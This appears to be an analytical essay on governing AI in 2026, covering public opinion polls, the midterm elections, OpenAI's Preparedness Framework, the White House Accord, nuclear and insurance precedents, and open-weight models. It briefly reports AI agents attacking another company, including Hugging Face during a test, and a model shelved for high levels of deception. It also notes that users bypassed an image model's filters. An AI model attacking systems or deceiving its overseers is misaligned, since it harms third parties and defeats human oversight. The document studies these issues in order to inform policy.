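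Americans also worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, found the same order. This is a little surprising so soon after the summer's disclosures about OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents.

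### Jobs, electricity bills and children

Everyday worries are more common than fear of extinction. YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 citizens that ended on 2 April, found that 45% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Among those asked about work, 76% were concerned that AI would replace jobs. Only 36% of employed people were concerned about their own job, hours or salary, which means that much of the worry about work is for other people.

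In a Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults in March, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) lists electricity costs, water use and noise as the opponents' main reasons. A YouGov survey about technology in general, conducted in February and March, found that 79% were concerned about its effect on children's development and 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race.

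People's worries about AI may be connected. CBS News found that Americans who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, by contrast, calls opposition to data centres and fear of extinction "two distinct channels". If worries about jobs and catastrophe are connected, a strong job market could ease some of the fear of catastrophe even if the danger stayed the same.

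### Opinion before and after July 2026

Comparing different polls says little about change because their wording differs so much. Several pollsters have repeated a question, however.

| Question | Pollster or source | Results |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac University Poll | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| AI is having a negative effect on society | Reuters/Ipsos | 36% (August 2026), 39% (September 2026) |
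| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center | 50% (June 2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | Pew Research Center | 64% (2024), 71% (June 2026) |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | 36% (late 2024), 45% (April 2026) |

The late-2024 YouGov figure comes from MarketingProfs, which reported a survey of 1,110 adults. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults its question about concern and excitement. The jobs figures are from Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago* (2026).

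The clearest increases in the table came before the July incidents. Answers to Quinnipiac's question, the only one with results in the table from both before and after July, barely changed afterwards. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that the Reuters/Ipsos figure for September was the highest since the question was first asked in March. But that poll had 1,277 respondents, and chance alone could easily produce a three-point rise between two samples of that size.

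General questions about harm may not detect a change in fear of catastrophe. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that this concern rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Some of the increase among liberals may have come after the incidents, but a comparison that starts in 2023 can't show how much. Similarly, when Engagious quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, liberals found them fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

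### What people want governments to do

More people support rules for AI than fear that it will cause human extinction. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, even if the standards slowed development. When Reuters/Ipsos made people choose which mattered more, 73% chose safe and responsible development and 23% chose keeping the United States ahead of the world.

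Support for a pause is less clear. Public First found that 48% of Americans favoured pausing and 31% favoured carrying on. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports 45% to 51% support for a pause across six Western countries. But when Quinnipiac offered four choices, only 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Many people who choose a pause from two options would evidently accept something milder.

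In a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, described in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 67% did not trust the government to regulate AI and 59% did not trust companies. People can want a law and still doubt that officials will apply it well, so this distrust weakens any claim that the public has given the government unlimited authority over AI.

### The November 2026 elections

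An election is a better test of public opinion than a poll, because candidates have to guess what will move voters and can lose if they guess wrong. AI was prominent in the November campaign. Birnbaum reported that industry figures, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had spent tens of millions of dollars to elect AI-friendly candidates and lobby for light regulation.

Most voters in the exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, but the question combined the two issues, so a voter angry about her electricity bill would have said yes. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills linked to data centres, and the safety of children who use chatbots. Its list of campaign issues doesn't include biological weapons or loss of control. Some politicians did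 talk about catastrophe that autumn, most visibly Sanders, with his bill to ban superintelligence, but most candidates seem to have thought that other AI issues would win them more votes.

The result gives the new Congress good reason to act on AI, but not a clear mandate to license frontier models. Members who want licensing will have to make the case for it themselves.

### The case against laws made in fear

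Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that frightened people focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is. He cites an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The median was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and $10 for a 99% chance. For a $20 fine, a less emotional prospect, the medians were $1 and $18. If voters treated human extinction from AI like the electric shock, they would demand nearly the same law whether the risk was 0.01% or 10%.

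Repetition can make this worse. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran describe how a claim spreads. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall examples of it. Those without evidence of their own take other people's alarm as evidence, and others repeat the claim because they don't want to look callous. Every repetition makes the danger easier to recall, so the belief spreads without new facts. Activists, journalists and companies can start this process on purpose.

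September 2026 had some features of a cascade. An Anthropic researcher resigned in public over the danger of extinction, and a colleague, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of it happening within a decade above 10%. Politico commissioned its poll that month, and websites on the left and right reported the 63% figure as news, though it added no information about the size of the risk. Yet the people who gave the warnings have worked on these systems, and OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. A cascade can spread a true belief as easily as a false one, and people can also ignore a real danger because everyone around them is ignoring it.

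Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic and two colleagues objected in *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a review of Sunstein's book, that fears also express people's values. Someone may dread a technology partly because a few rich men control it, and a better estimate of the death toll wouldn't answer that concern. Their objection is fair when people disagree about how much risk is acceptable, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how much risk there is.

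### Three Mile Island

The usual cautionary example of public fear of a technology is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. People nearby received, on average, less radiation than a chest X-ray gives. The governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and about 144,000 people left. A presidential commission later concluded that the accident's main health effect was mental stress.

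Regulators then tightened the rules on training, control rooms and emergency plans, and plants under construction became slower and more expensive to finish. Critics of those rules argue that fear held back a fairly safe source of energy and left Americans breathing more coal smoke, which kills many people every year. Others point out that utilities had been cancelling reactors since the mid-1970s, as costs and interest rates rose and electricity demand grew more slowly than they had expected. Both explanations are probably partly true, and it is hard to tell how much of the decline fear caused.

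The reactor comparison is useful because the July incidents also alarmed people without killing anyone. But engineers could estimate a reactor's chance of failure from the known failure rates of its pumps and valves, so they could say with some confidence that the public had overreacted. Nobody has comparable figures for a frontier model, so neither side in the AI dispute can be as confident about whether the public is overreacting.

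### Fear and arms control

Fear has also helped governments act sensibly. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, argue that fear of nuclear catastrophe built public support for arms control. They also cite the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development and stockpiling of such weapons after pressure from scientists and public health bodies. Drawing on the philosopher Hans Jonas, they argue that fear can be a useful guide because people agree more easily on which evils to avoid than on which goods to pursue.

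Public fear was only part of the reason for these successes. When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, scientists had already measured radioactive fallout in milk and in children's teeth. Public alarm can get a treaty signed without ensuring that anyone checks compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing it.

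### What fear can justify

Widespread fear is a good reason for a government to look into the risk, for example by holding hearings and funding tests of what AI models can do. It is also a reason for officials to tell the public honestly what they know and don't know. The confusion at Three Mile Island suggests that officials should decide before an emergency who will speak and what to say.

The case for emergency planning is also strong, because most of it is useful whatever the odds of an AI catastrophe. A city that can supply clean water after an AI-assisted attack can also do so after a flood. The public would probably support it. In 2023, 64% of Britons told YouGov that their government should make contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, though 88% wanted them for nuclear threats.

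Public fear doesn't show how large the risk is, however many people share it. Governments need better grounds than a poll to stop a company from releasing a model, such as evidence that the model helps people make weapons or escapes its operators' control.

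## The case for industry self-regulation

AI companies hold most of the evidence that could justify stopping a release. Their engineers run the tests, keep the logs of what each agent did and know which safeguards have failed. Supporters of self-regulation think that the people with this knowledge should also write the rules, and that the companies stand to lose enough from an accident to write good ones.

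### Knowledge, speed and reputation

A developer can test a model during training, before anyone outside the company knows it exists. If users later discover a way around a safeguard, the developer's engineers can often block it within days. By contrast, California took fifteen months after the veto of SB 1047 to bring a narrower law into force.

A company's policy can also cover its model in every country where customers use it. Companies from different countries can agree on joint promises faster than governments can agree on treaties. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including firms from the United States, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, promised to publish safety frameworks. The British and South Korean governments had brought them together, so the agreement wasn't entirely the industry's own work.

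Supporters also expect commercial pressure to make AI companies careful. A bank whose AI agent leaks client records can switch to another supplier, and researchers can leave for a rival. Investors have a great deal at stake. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) reports that many on Wall Street expect Anthropic's first sale of shares to value it at more than $2 trillion. Sanger also describes a case of restraint in September, when OpenAI shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it showed high levels of what the company labels deception. OpenAI apparently did so without an order from any regulator.

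Senator Brian Schatz draws the opposite conclusion from the same share sales. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that he asked the Senate whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. Both sides have a point, because a disaster would destroy much of a company's value but might never happen, while delaying a product costs money now.

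Reputation also protects a company's customers better than it protects outsiders. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that market forces already encourage companies to guard against small risks and against product accidents, which mainly hurt their customers, but discipline companies too little when a catastrophe would fall on outsiders. A bank has reason to stop using a model that leaks its records, for example, but may still find the model useful after a stranger uses it to start an epidemic.

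### How a safety framework works

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework begins by naming the dangers the company will track. A danger qualifies if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which is far above the figures in SB 53. The three dangers that qualified are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI put several abilities related to loss of control, such as undermining safeguards, on a separate list for further research, which doesn't have the same thresholds.

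Each tracked danger has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new one.

Staff then test the model, starting with automated tests that are easy enough to repeat often. If the results look worrying, they follow up with slower work, such as trials by human experts. They report the findings to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold.

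OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before a model rated High is released. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, because someone could steal it or it could act on its own before launch. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. One safeguard used a fast filter to pick out conversations about biology and a second, slower model to check whether the content was dangerous.

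The Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and recommends what to do, but it can't block a release. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may do so without the group's involvement. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members. The board can reverse the decision, with advice from its Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general insisted that this committee have the power to halt a release, so a public official now requires one part of the company's self-regulation.

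Finally, OpenAI publishes a summary of its tests and safeguards when it releases the model. This used to be voluntary, but SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

The procedure has an advantage over an improvised decision because the company commits to a threshold before it knows which product will cross it or how much a delay will cost. But the framework is still subject to the competitive pressure that the race model describes, because it lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and still keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

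### The Frontier Model Forum

Companies could reduce that pressure by agreeing on rules together. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to support such cooperation, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes guidance on testing and safety frameworks, and it helped set up a research fund of more than $10 million. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses in their models, and capabilities that worried them.

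Sharing this information is useful because an attacker whom one company blocks can open an account with another. If the first company passes on the method, the second can prepare for it. But the forum doesn't inspect or punish its members, and a company can leave if it dislikes the guidance.

### The White House Accord

The Accord of September 2026 goes further than shared guidance, because it commits each company to let outsiders check its work. According to Stan (2026), in *'This is a start'*, Zuckerberg came up with the idea after talking to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for China's president. He circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gathered support for it. Administration officials also helped shape the text, so the finished page was not purely the industry's work.

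Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep the model from hacking or otherwise entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
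3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. President Trump also signed. According to Hindustan Times, the guests who attended the White House meeting but did not sign included Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir. Microsoft and Amazon both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so the lack of their signatures can't simply mean that they reject joint work on safety.

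The one-page Accord leaves out a great deal. Stan found no penalties and no timeline. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company chooses its own auditor, who might be lenient in the hope of being hired again. None of the four layers includes a capability threshold, requires a company to hold back a model that fails a test, or requires it to publish an auditor's findings.

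In the third layer, an auditor checks whether controls work "as intended", and so has to start from what the company intended. A company that sets itself a weak standard and meets it could pass the audit.

News reports differ on how much access outsiders would get. Sanger wrote that the companies had committed to embedding outside experts who could blow the whistle, which would go beyond the 2023 pledges. The four layers, as Republic World quotes them, mention only an auditor or evaluator, who might visit only occasionally. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the White House added target dates on 3 December, including the end of 2026 for hiring the auditors.

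The signatories also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, which could expose them to antitrust suits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm briefing, notes that plaintiffs have already filed such suits over the companies' alleged coordination to pace AI development. An agreement on release dates would do more to slow a race than a standard for reporting security flaws, but it probably also carries more legal risk.

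### Why the administration prefers self-regulation

Trump's main argument is about growth. Hours before he announced the Accord, he promised never to "stifle" a technology that he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution, according to Business Standard's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). His administration also argues that regulation would let China overtake the United States. That argument is stronger against a long approval process than against outside audits, which the Accord calls for. If a voluntary audit doesn't give China the lead, a law requiring the same audit probably wouldn't either.

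Officials also doubt that new rules would come in time. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the Accord far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never happen. Sanger agrees about the delay, noting that the Biden administration needed about eighteen months to get China to agree to a single sentence on keeping nuclear decisions in human hands. But Sacks compared the Accord only with a treaty, and Congress can pass a domestic law without China's consent.

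Vice President JD Vance told NBC News that developers, not the state, should bear the main responsibility for what AI does, and that too much regulation might protect them from that responsibility. Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026) reports that he had earlier told companies not to ask for regulation of dangerous systems but to stop if they were building a Frankenstein. His concern about regulation is reasonable if courts accept compliance as a defence, but the liability clause that Amodei wants would prevent them from doing so.

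The administration also suspects the companies' motives. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026) reported that Vance has asked why leading AI firms want the government to regulate them. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for a "moat", meaning rules that keep smaller competitors out, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). This is a fair worry about laws that large firms help to write, and it also applies to the Accord, because the chief executive of one of those firms drafted it.

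Trump has said existing law already covers misconduct, through the Justice Department and the FBI. Those bodies can prosecute a company for a crime, but usually only after the harm has happened. When a reporter asked why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Even if that is true of the current leaders, it may not be true of the people who replace them.

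Nobody in this group has ruled out legislation completely. The Accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time", and Vance has called for Congress and the White House to agree on rules. Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fall short. However, Gold and Talcott noted that the pact left questions about enforcement (*Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, 2026). Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledges for President Biden, told Sanger that his colleagues had known voluntary promises would not be enough, which is why Biden followed them with an executive order.

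### The nuclear operators' institute

The best precedent for self-regulation comes from the nuclear power industry. In December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards at their reactors. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which describes the companies' position after the accident. The public and the regulator would blame the whole industry for the worst operator's mistake, so every company had a reason to care how the others ran their plants.

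INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who watch people work, look for bad habits and compare the plant with the best in the industry. INPO then scores the plant from 1 to 5. It keeps the scores from the public, but chief executives learn the plants' rankings at an annual meeting. Rees thought that embarrassment in front of their peers motivated them strongly. Confidentiality also makes staff more willing to admit mistakes, though people who live near a plant can't see its score.

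Insurance gives nuclear operators a financial reason to listen to INPO. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the operators own together, insures their plants against damage and considers INPO's scores when it sets premiums. Under federal law, if an accident does more damage to the public than the plant's own policy covers, every operator has to contribute up to about $160 million for each of its reactors, however safe its own plants are. Across roughly 95 reactors, that comes to about $15 billion.

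INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, has relied on the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to close plants, as the case of Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania shows. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years, but the owner made serious changes only after the commission ordered a shutdown in March 1987, having learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board blaming the company's leaders, and the top executives left.

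American reactors became much more reliable in the following decades. In 1980 they produced less than 60% of the electricity they could have produced at full power, and by the early 2000s they produced about 90%. Emergency shutdowns became rarer too. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but its effect is hard to separate from the effects of federal rules, which tightened over the same period, and of operators' financial incentive to keep their reactors running.

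### Which of those conditions AI companies share

Like nuclear operators, AI companies depend to some extent on each other's safety. If one company's model contributed to a massacre, legislators would probably restrict all of them. The United States also has far fewer frontier AI developers than the dozens of companies that founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), so the developers should find it easier to monitor each other.

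But the electricity companies of 1979 mostly had local monopolies, so a company in Georgia lost no customers by teaching one in Ohio how to run a safer control room. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and researchers, and an inspector from one would see valuable secrets at the other. After a small accident at one company, customers may even switch to its rivals. Each company is therefore harmed by the other's accidents only when they are big enough to damage the whole industry.

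AI companies also lack the institutions that made the nuclear arrangement work. The Frontier Model Forum has no equivalent of INPO's inspections. The Accord's auditors could do some of these inspections, but they report to the company's own board, so the other chief executives might never hear about a bad result. No federal law makes Google help pay for a disaster that xAI causes. No federal agency licenses frontier models, so a developer has no operating licence to lose.

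Nuclear inspectors could also judge a plant against years of operating experience and well-understood physics. Inspectors at an AI company can check whether staff follow its safety framework, but nobody yet knows how reliably a good framework prevents a catastrophe.

### Regulation by insurance

Insurers could inspect AI companies and put financial pressure on them without a new regulator. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can charge careful companies less, send inspectors, refuse to cover dangerous practices, and fund safety research that helps all its customers. Legal scholars call this regulation by insurance, but they also worry about moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when somebody else will pay for the damage. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts prevent more harm than the moral hazard causes.

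The owners of the hypothetical $100 billion firm discussed earlier wouldn't pay $300 million a year to remove a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, because their own expected loss was only $100 million a year. Now suppose a law makes the firm insure itself for $250 billion.

- If the insurer can see whether the firm uses the safeguard, it charges about $250 million a year without it and nothing with it (ignoring the insurer's own costs and profit). The safeguard now saves the owners $350 million a year, counting their own expected loss, so they buy it.
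- If the insurer can't see the safeguard, it charges the same either way. The safeguard again saves the owners only $100 million, and they don't buy it.
- If the insurer can't see the safeguard and the policy covers the full $1 trillion, the owners lose nothing in a disaster. They now have less reason to be careful than they had without insurance.

The insurer has to be able to judge the risk, and much depends on who buys and who sells the policy. Trout cites industries where insurers enforced safety codes, audited their customers and even lobbied for stricter regulation. In other industries, insurers failed to coordinate or set prices too low to attract more customers. Some encouraged policyholders to protect themselves from lawsuits by ticking boxes or hiding information, which can make a company look careful without making anyone safer.

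Trout concludes that insurance could do the most good for catastrophes that harm people outside the company, because companies face the least market pressure to prevent these and people are especially bad at judging rare disasters. The problems he finds in frontier AI include a race for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that one company pays for and its rivals copy. But he doesn't expect ordinary insurers to fix these problems, because their policies typically exclude catastrophic risks.

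Trout therefore wants a law that requires a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together. Like the nuclear operators' insurer, it would spread the cost of one developer's accident among them all. A single insurer couldn't lose customers to a cheaper rival with lower standards. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through a "pure captive", an insurer that it owns alone, since the risk would then stay with the developer. He thinks the scheme would work best if a developer had to pay for an accident even if nobody proved it careless, which would also make box-ticking less useful.

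Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which might benefit from such a law, though he says the company did not fund the research. His proposal also gives the state a larger role than most supporters of self-regulation want. A developer has little reason to buy $250 billion of cover voluntarily, since the policy would mainly protect strangers. Even if the law required it, somebody would have to supply the money, and $250 billion is more than sixteen times what the nuclear operators have jointly promised to pay.

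## The case for openly released models

A regulator or an insurer can watch five companies more easily than five thousand, but this advantage depends on very few organizations controlling the strongest models. Supporters of open release think that such concentration is too great a drawback, for reasons of both security and power.

### More people looking for faults

The security argument comes from open-source software. Anyone can read the code of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, so a stranger may spot a flaw that its developers missed and send them a fix. The programmer Eric Raymond summed this up as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". With AI, defenders can also use a model to search their own software for weaknesses.

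Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues that most people would use powerful models to create and protect. He would feel safer if the world's experts on computer security and biological weapons worked with such models than if only a handful of people at one company did. Attackers would have the models too, but a hospital's staff, for example, can examine its network from the inside and repair it before anyone attacks.

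Openness helps only if somebody looks for flaws. A flaw called Heartbleed went unreported for two years in OpenSSL, open-source software that protected a large share of the world's websites, until researchers reported it in 2014. A model's weights are also much harder to inspect than code, because nobody can find a fault by reading billions of numbers. If someone repairs an open model, every user has to install the new version, while a company with a closed model can update it for everybody at once. The argument for openness therefore applies more strongly to the software that models help to defend than to the models themselves.

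### Studying a model from the inside

A researcher who rents access to a closed model can send it questions and read the answers. If she has the model's weights, she can also trace how it reaches an answer, retrain it, and repeat an experiment years later. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies regularly retire closed models, which prevents other scientists from reproducing published results. Safety filters can also block legitimate work, such as simulating how people behave online, including the toxic comments they write.

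The strongest argument for open release is that it allows independent checks. An outsider who has the weights can test a company's claims without its permission, whereas the Accord's auditors work for the companies that choose them.

But a model's weights don't show what data it was trained on. Without that data, a researcher may be unable to tell whether the model solved a test problem or had already seen the answer. A company could also give selected researchers full access without publishing anything. That would preserve much of the scientific benefit of open release, but the company would choose who could scrutinize its model unless a law took that choice away.

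### Who holds the power

Howard worries most that restricting access to models will concentrate political power. People inside an AI company can use the full model without limits, while customers get a restricted service. If AI becomes as powerful as its developers expect, a few firms, or a government that controls them, could gain an advantage that nobody else could check. He argues that restricting models for safety makes them more valuable to control, and he expects ambitious people to respond by stealing the weights or working their way into the organisations that hold them.

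Kapoor and colleagues make the more modest argument that people who download an open model can set their own limits on what it may do, whereas the developer of a closed model sets them alone for users everywhere. Using a variety of models also improves security. If most hospitals depend on the same model, one flaw endangers them all, much as shared flaws let worms spread through millions of Windows computers in the 2000s.

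Open weights don't remove every concentration of power. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that releasing weights will do much to reduce the power of the few companies that supply chips and computing. A firm that publishes its weights this year can also keep its next model private.

### Rules for models or rules for uses

Howard would regulate what people do with AI instead of how companies develop it. He thinks nobody can guarantee that a model will never cause harm, because it is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen. But a law can punish fraudsters and require safety checks before anyone connects an AI system to a chemical laboratory.

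He also expects rules on development to protect the largest companies. Suppose that getting a licence costs $20 million in tests and paperwork. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. The start-up might give up, even if its model was the safer one.

This argument has two weaknesses. A use-based rule deters people who have something to lose, but not someone willing to die in his own attack. Developing a model can also cause harm, although Howard claimed it can't because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. The July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, happened during a test, so a rule on uses would have to cover a developer's own experiments to prevent a similar attack.

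### Measuring marginal risk

Whether open models need special rules depends on how much danger they add. Kapoor and colleagues, 25 researchers from universities, nonprofits and companies including Meta and Hugging Face, proposed six steps for finding out. The following example applies the steps to phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that trick people into giving up their passwords. The figures are invented.

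1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how. A thief with little skill downloads an open model and has it write personal emails to office workers.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open models. The thief can already write 1,000 such emails a week by hand.
3. Examine the existing defences. Email filters stop 95% of the messages, so 50 arrive. If 2% of those succeed, the thief has one victim a week.
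4. Estimate what open models add. With the model the thief sends 10,000 emails and has ten victims, nine more than before. But a closed chatbot might have written 8,000 of them, since a phishing email can look like ordinary marketing, and that would have produced eight victims. Compared with closed models, the open model adds only two.
5. Ask how easily defenders can respond. If better filters stop 99% of the messages, the thief's 10,000 emails produce two victims.
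6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. The example assumes that the model's emails are no more convincing than the thief's. If they fooled 6% of readers, there would be six victims even with the better filters.

Two people who agree on every figure here could still disagree about the danger if one compares the open model with no AI and the other with a chatbot.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven earlier studies and found six of them incomplete. Julian Hazell's 2023 paper on phishing, for example, described the threat clearly but hardly examined how well existing filters work. Hazell also used closed OpenAI models to write his sample emails, so the risk he described applies at least as much to closed models as to open ones. An incomplete study can still be right, as Kapoor and colleagues stressed, but it doesn't show by itself that open models make society less safe.

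The method can also produce evidence against open release. The same researchers found a considerable marginal risk from open image models, because people can adapt them to make sexual pictures of a particular person without that person's consent. Users easily bypassed the filters in one such model, Stable Diffusion.

These assessments date from February 2024, and some are probably out of date. Kapoor and colleagues rated the added risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, but they assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. Their method doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers that nobody has thought of, and they left AI takeover out of their analysis. If developers use the method to compare each new open model only with the last one, every release can look nearly harmless while the total risk grows.

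### Protect the targets

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton argue from cases like phishing that the main defences against misuse have to be close to the target. A model that writes persuasive emails can't distinguish a sender who wants to sell shoes from one who wants to steal passwords, because the difference lies in what the sender does next. If developers train the model to refuse such requests, they block honest users, and if they don't, criminals can use it. For phishing, the defences close to the target are email filters, browsers that warn about fake websites, and staff who know what to look for. They work whether the email came from a person, a closed chatbot or an open model.

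They call this approach resilience, meaning a system's ability to cope with harm, which includes preventing damage as well as recovering from it. Their 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, proposes AI-assisted security tests for schools, hospitals and power grids, and more rewards for people who report software flaws.

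Kapoor and Narayanan's precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found far more flaws than any human could, and anyone can download one. They became mainly a defensive tool because software makers could run them first and had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was much less orderly, and that teenagers could bring down major websites. They don't expect an easy transition this time either.

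Supporters of open release think restrictions on models would delay their spread by a few months at most. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have worked partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, while the main techniques for building AI are widely known. If governments rely on restriction and it fails, they will face AI-enabled attacks with weak defences.

Kapoor and Narayanan see it as an advantage that resilience doesn't impose costs on AI companies. Under the externality argument, that is a drawback, because a hospital, for example, pays to protect itself from a danger that somebody else profited from. A government could cover the cost, perhaps by taxing AI companies. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have neglected resilience, which needs money and cooperation from many agencies, while a president can restrict a few companies with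 one order. This neglect is a serious problem for their proposal, because the defences won't protect anyone without funding.

### Biological attacks

Resilience looks weakest against a pandemic. In a post published by Anthropic on 27 July 2026, Amodei warned that a capable enough model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the first vaccine that December. Although this was extraordinarily fast, about 300,000 Americans had died by then, and most people still had to wait months for a dose. Vaccines take longer to deploy than software repairs, which can reach millions of computers overnight, because every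 dose has to be manufactured and injected.

Kapoor and Narayanan would try to stop the attack earlier. A would-be attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, which a chatbot can't simply provide. Governments could track dangerous materials and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. They could also pay trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would also work against an attacker who used no AI.

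The disagreement therefore depends on whether an attacker would have to pass a checkpoint, such as a DNA supplier that screens its customers. If so, the defence can be fast and fairly cheap. If Amodei is right about widely available materials, there may be nowhere to stop the attacker. The comparison with phishing also fails because a single missed attack could do far more harm. A filter that stops 99% of fraudulent emails is a good filter, but a system that stopped 99 attempted pandemics out of 100 could still leave millions dead. Experiments, rather than analogies, are needed to settle how much open models help such an attacker.

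### The open-weights letter of July 2026

The dispute became a public campaign in summer 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model nearly as good as the best American ones, and the Trump administration was considering action against such models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes the release as the trigger for an industry letter defending open weights.

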